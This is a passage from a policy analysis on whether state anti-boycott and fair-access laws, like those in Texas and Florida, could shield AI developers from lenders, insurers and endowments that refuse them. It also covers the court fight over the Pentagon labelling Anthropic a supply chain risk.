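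If a bank refuses data center loans and its credit committee writes that AI chips lose value quickly and that a moratorium could leave a site half built, the bank has an ordinary business purpose. If a second bank refuses the same loans after joining an alliance that wants AI companies to slow down, the comptroller could list it even if its credit files contained the same worries. The same would be true if the borrower were a property company that only leased space to an AI developer, because the Texas definition also protects companies that do business with a protected one.

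Even the first bank could face legal problems under Florida's law, which requires banks to analyze the risks "unique to each" customer. A rule against all data centers skips that analysis.

The state would have a weak case against an insurer that excludes AI liability because it can't estimate the claims. The insurer still covers the AI developer against fire and theft. The case would be stronger if the insurer sold AI cover to everyone except developers and its chairman said that developers didn't deserve it. Tennessee's fair access law separately requires insurers to base decisions on each customer's own expected losses, and a standard exclusion could conflict with that rule. But the law specifically forbids insurers to base decisions on politics and religion, not on the customer's industry.

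**An endowment that screens out frontier AI companies on ethical grounds** is the clearest boycott of the three, because there is no credit analysis to argue about, but it is also the hardest to punish. Texas can't divest from a private university, because the university has no shares to sell. The contracting part of the law might not apply either. Alabama's version, for example, covers only for-profit companies.

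The state could pressure the endowment's asset manager instead, as Texas did with BlackRock over funds that restricted oil and gas. A manager that wanted state business might decide not to sell an AI-free fund, and the endowment would then have to build its own portfolio.

An AI version would have the same legal problems as SB 13, because "any action" could include signing an open letter about the dangers of AI.

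### The Pentagon's penalty on Anthropic

The federal government has already penalized one company for refusing certain dealings, but that company was itself an AI developer. Anthropic insisted on limits to military use of its Claude models because of concerns about mass surveillance and autonomous armed drones. In February 2026, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused it of endangering national security, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In March, the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The designation allowed the government to stop contractors from using Claude in defense work.

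Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts and got opposite results. In August, a federal judge in California found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company, according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). The retaliation was for Anthropic's public statements about how governments should use AI, which the First Amendment protects.

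On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, 2 to 1. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the risk depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It reasoned that a company that can train restrictions into a model could stop the model from doing work the department considers necessary. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law didn't treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, a news report reposted by Formosa Deportiva.

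Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are few to predict from. Contractors have to comply with the surviving designation until the court or the government changes it.

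The dispute resembles the anti-boycott laws in some respects. In both, a government uses its contracts to punish a company for limiting its business, and the penalty can affect firms that weren't involved in the original disagreement. As with SB 13, the courts also had to consider whether the government was responding to a company's speech or its conduct.

But the Pentagon was the customer that Anthropic had refused, and it claimed to be protecting its own operations, whereas Texas is protecting oil companies from third parties. A buyer can reasonably reject a product that doesn't meet its needs, though this better justifies canceling the contract than telling other contractors what they may use. The appeals court's reasoning also does little to help a state defend an anti-boycott law. The court said that Anthropic's motives didn't matter, but a Texas official has to consider motive to tell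 a boycott from a credit decision.

The ruling also doesn't give the government an obvious way to punish banks that shun AI companies, because those banks don't supply the Pentagon with software. It matters more to other technology suppliers. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could use the same power against any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with its needs.

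In this dispute Anthropic was in the position of a bank refusing a customer, which should make AI companies wary of laws against refusing to deal. These companies turn away customers and forbid some uses of their models. If legislators adapted Florida's rule for banks to AI services, a developer might have to sell its model to any lawful business unless it could quantify the risk.

### Conditions that favor a law for AI

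Texas and West Virginia had a large local industry to protect, legislatures friendly to it, out-of-state financial firms to blame and, after the Texas law passed, a text that other states could copy. Of these, AI companies clearly have only an existing text to copy.

Most frontier AI companies are in California, where the legislature regulates them. Other states mainly host their data centers. None of those states is known to depend on AI for its budget the way Texas and West Virginia depend on fossil fuels. That could change in states that gain many data centers, especially if in-state producers sell gas to power them, since those producers would then have their own reason to lobby for AI.

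Legislators are less friendly to AI than they were to oil. Nearly every House Republican voted for the 2025 moratorium on state AI rules, according to the Center for American Progress Action's *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments’ Ability*, but it was part of a budget bill they wanted to pass for other reasons. In Florida, which already has a broad fair access law, the state Senate unanimously approved limits on large data centers in February 2026, Mahoney reported for the Tampa Bay Times. The bill has since become law, according to FSU College of Law's *Data Centers and Infrastructure Considerations* (2026). By May, legislators in nine states had proposed data center moratoriums. Most voters in exit polls expect AI to do more harm than good, so few legislators would want to sponsor a bill to protect AI companies from banks.

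A Florida senator who dislikes data centers might still vote for a general fair access law, on the view that banks shouldn't decide which lawful businesses may borrow. Such laws are therefore a more likely source of protection for AI companies than a law that names AI.

The industry also lacks an out-of-state opponent for politicians to attack, as BlackRock was in Texas. The most visible opponents of data centers are local residents, who vote. While so many investors want to finance AI, a developer that loses one lender can usually find another, so it has little reason to lobby for a law. Of these conditions, the supply of finance could change fastest. Spending $10.3 trillion by 2032 would take well over $1 trillion a year, and few industries could raise that much if several of the largest banks withdrew, for example after a serious accident.

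A sponsor could add AI to Alabama's list in a few words, perhaps in a bill mostly about farming or timber. Arkansas's law is another possible model because it also forbids state and local governments themselves to boycott protected industries, according to Akin Gump's *SB 62* (2023). If legislators added data centers to that list, a city that refused to sell land to a developer might be breaking the law. This would affect the institutions that are turning AI companies away. It probably wouldn't stop a county from denying a zoning permit, because that is land regulation and not a refusal to trade.
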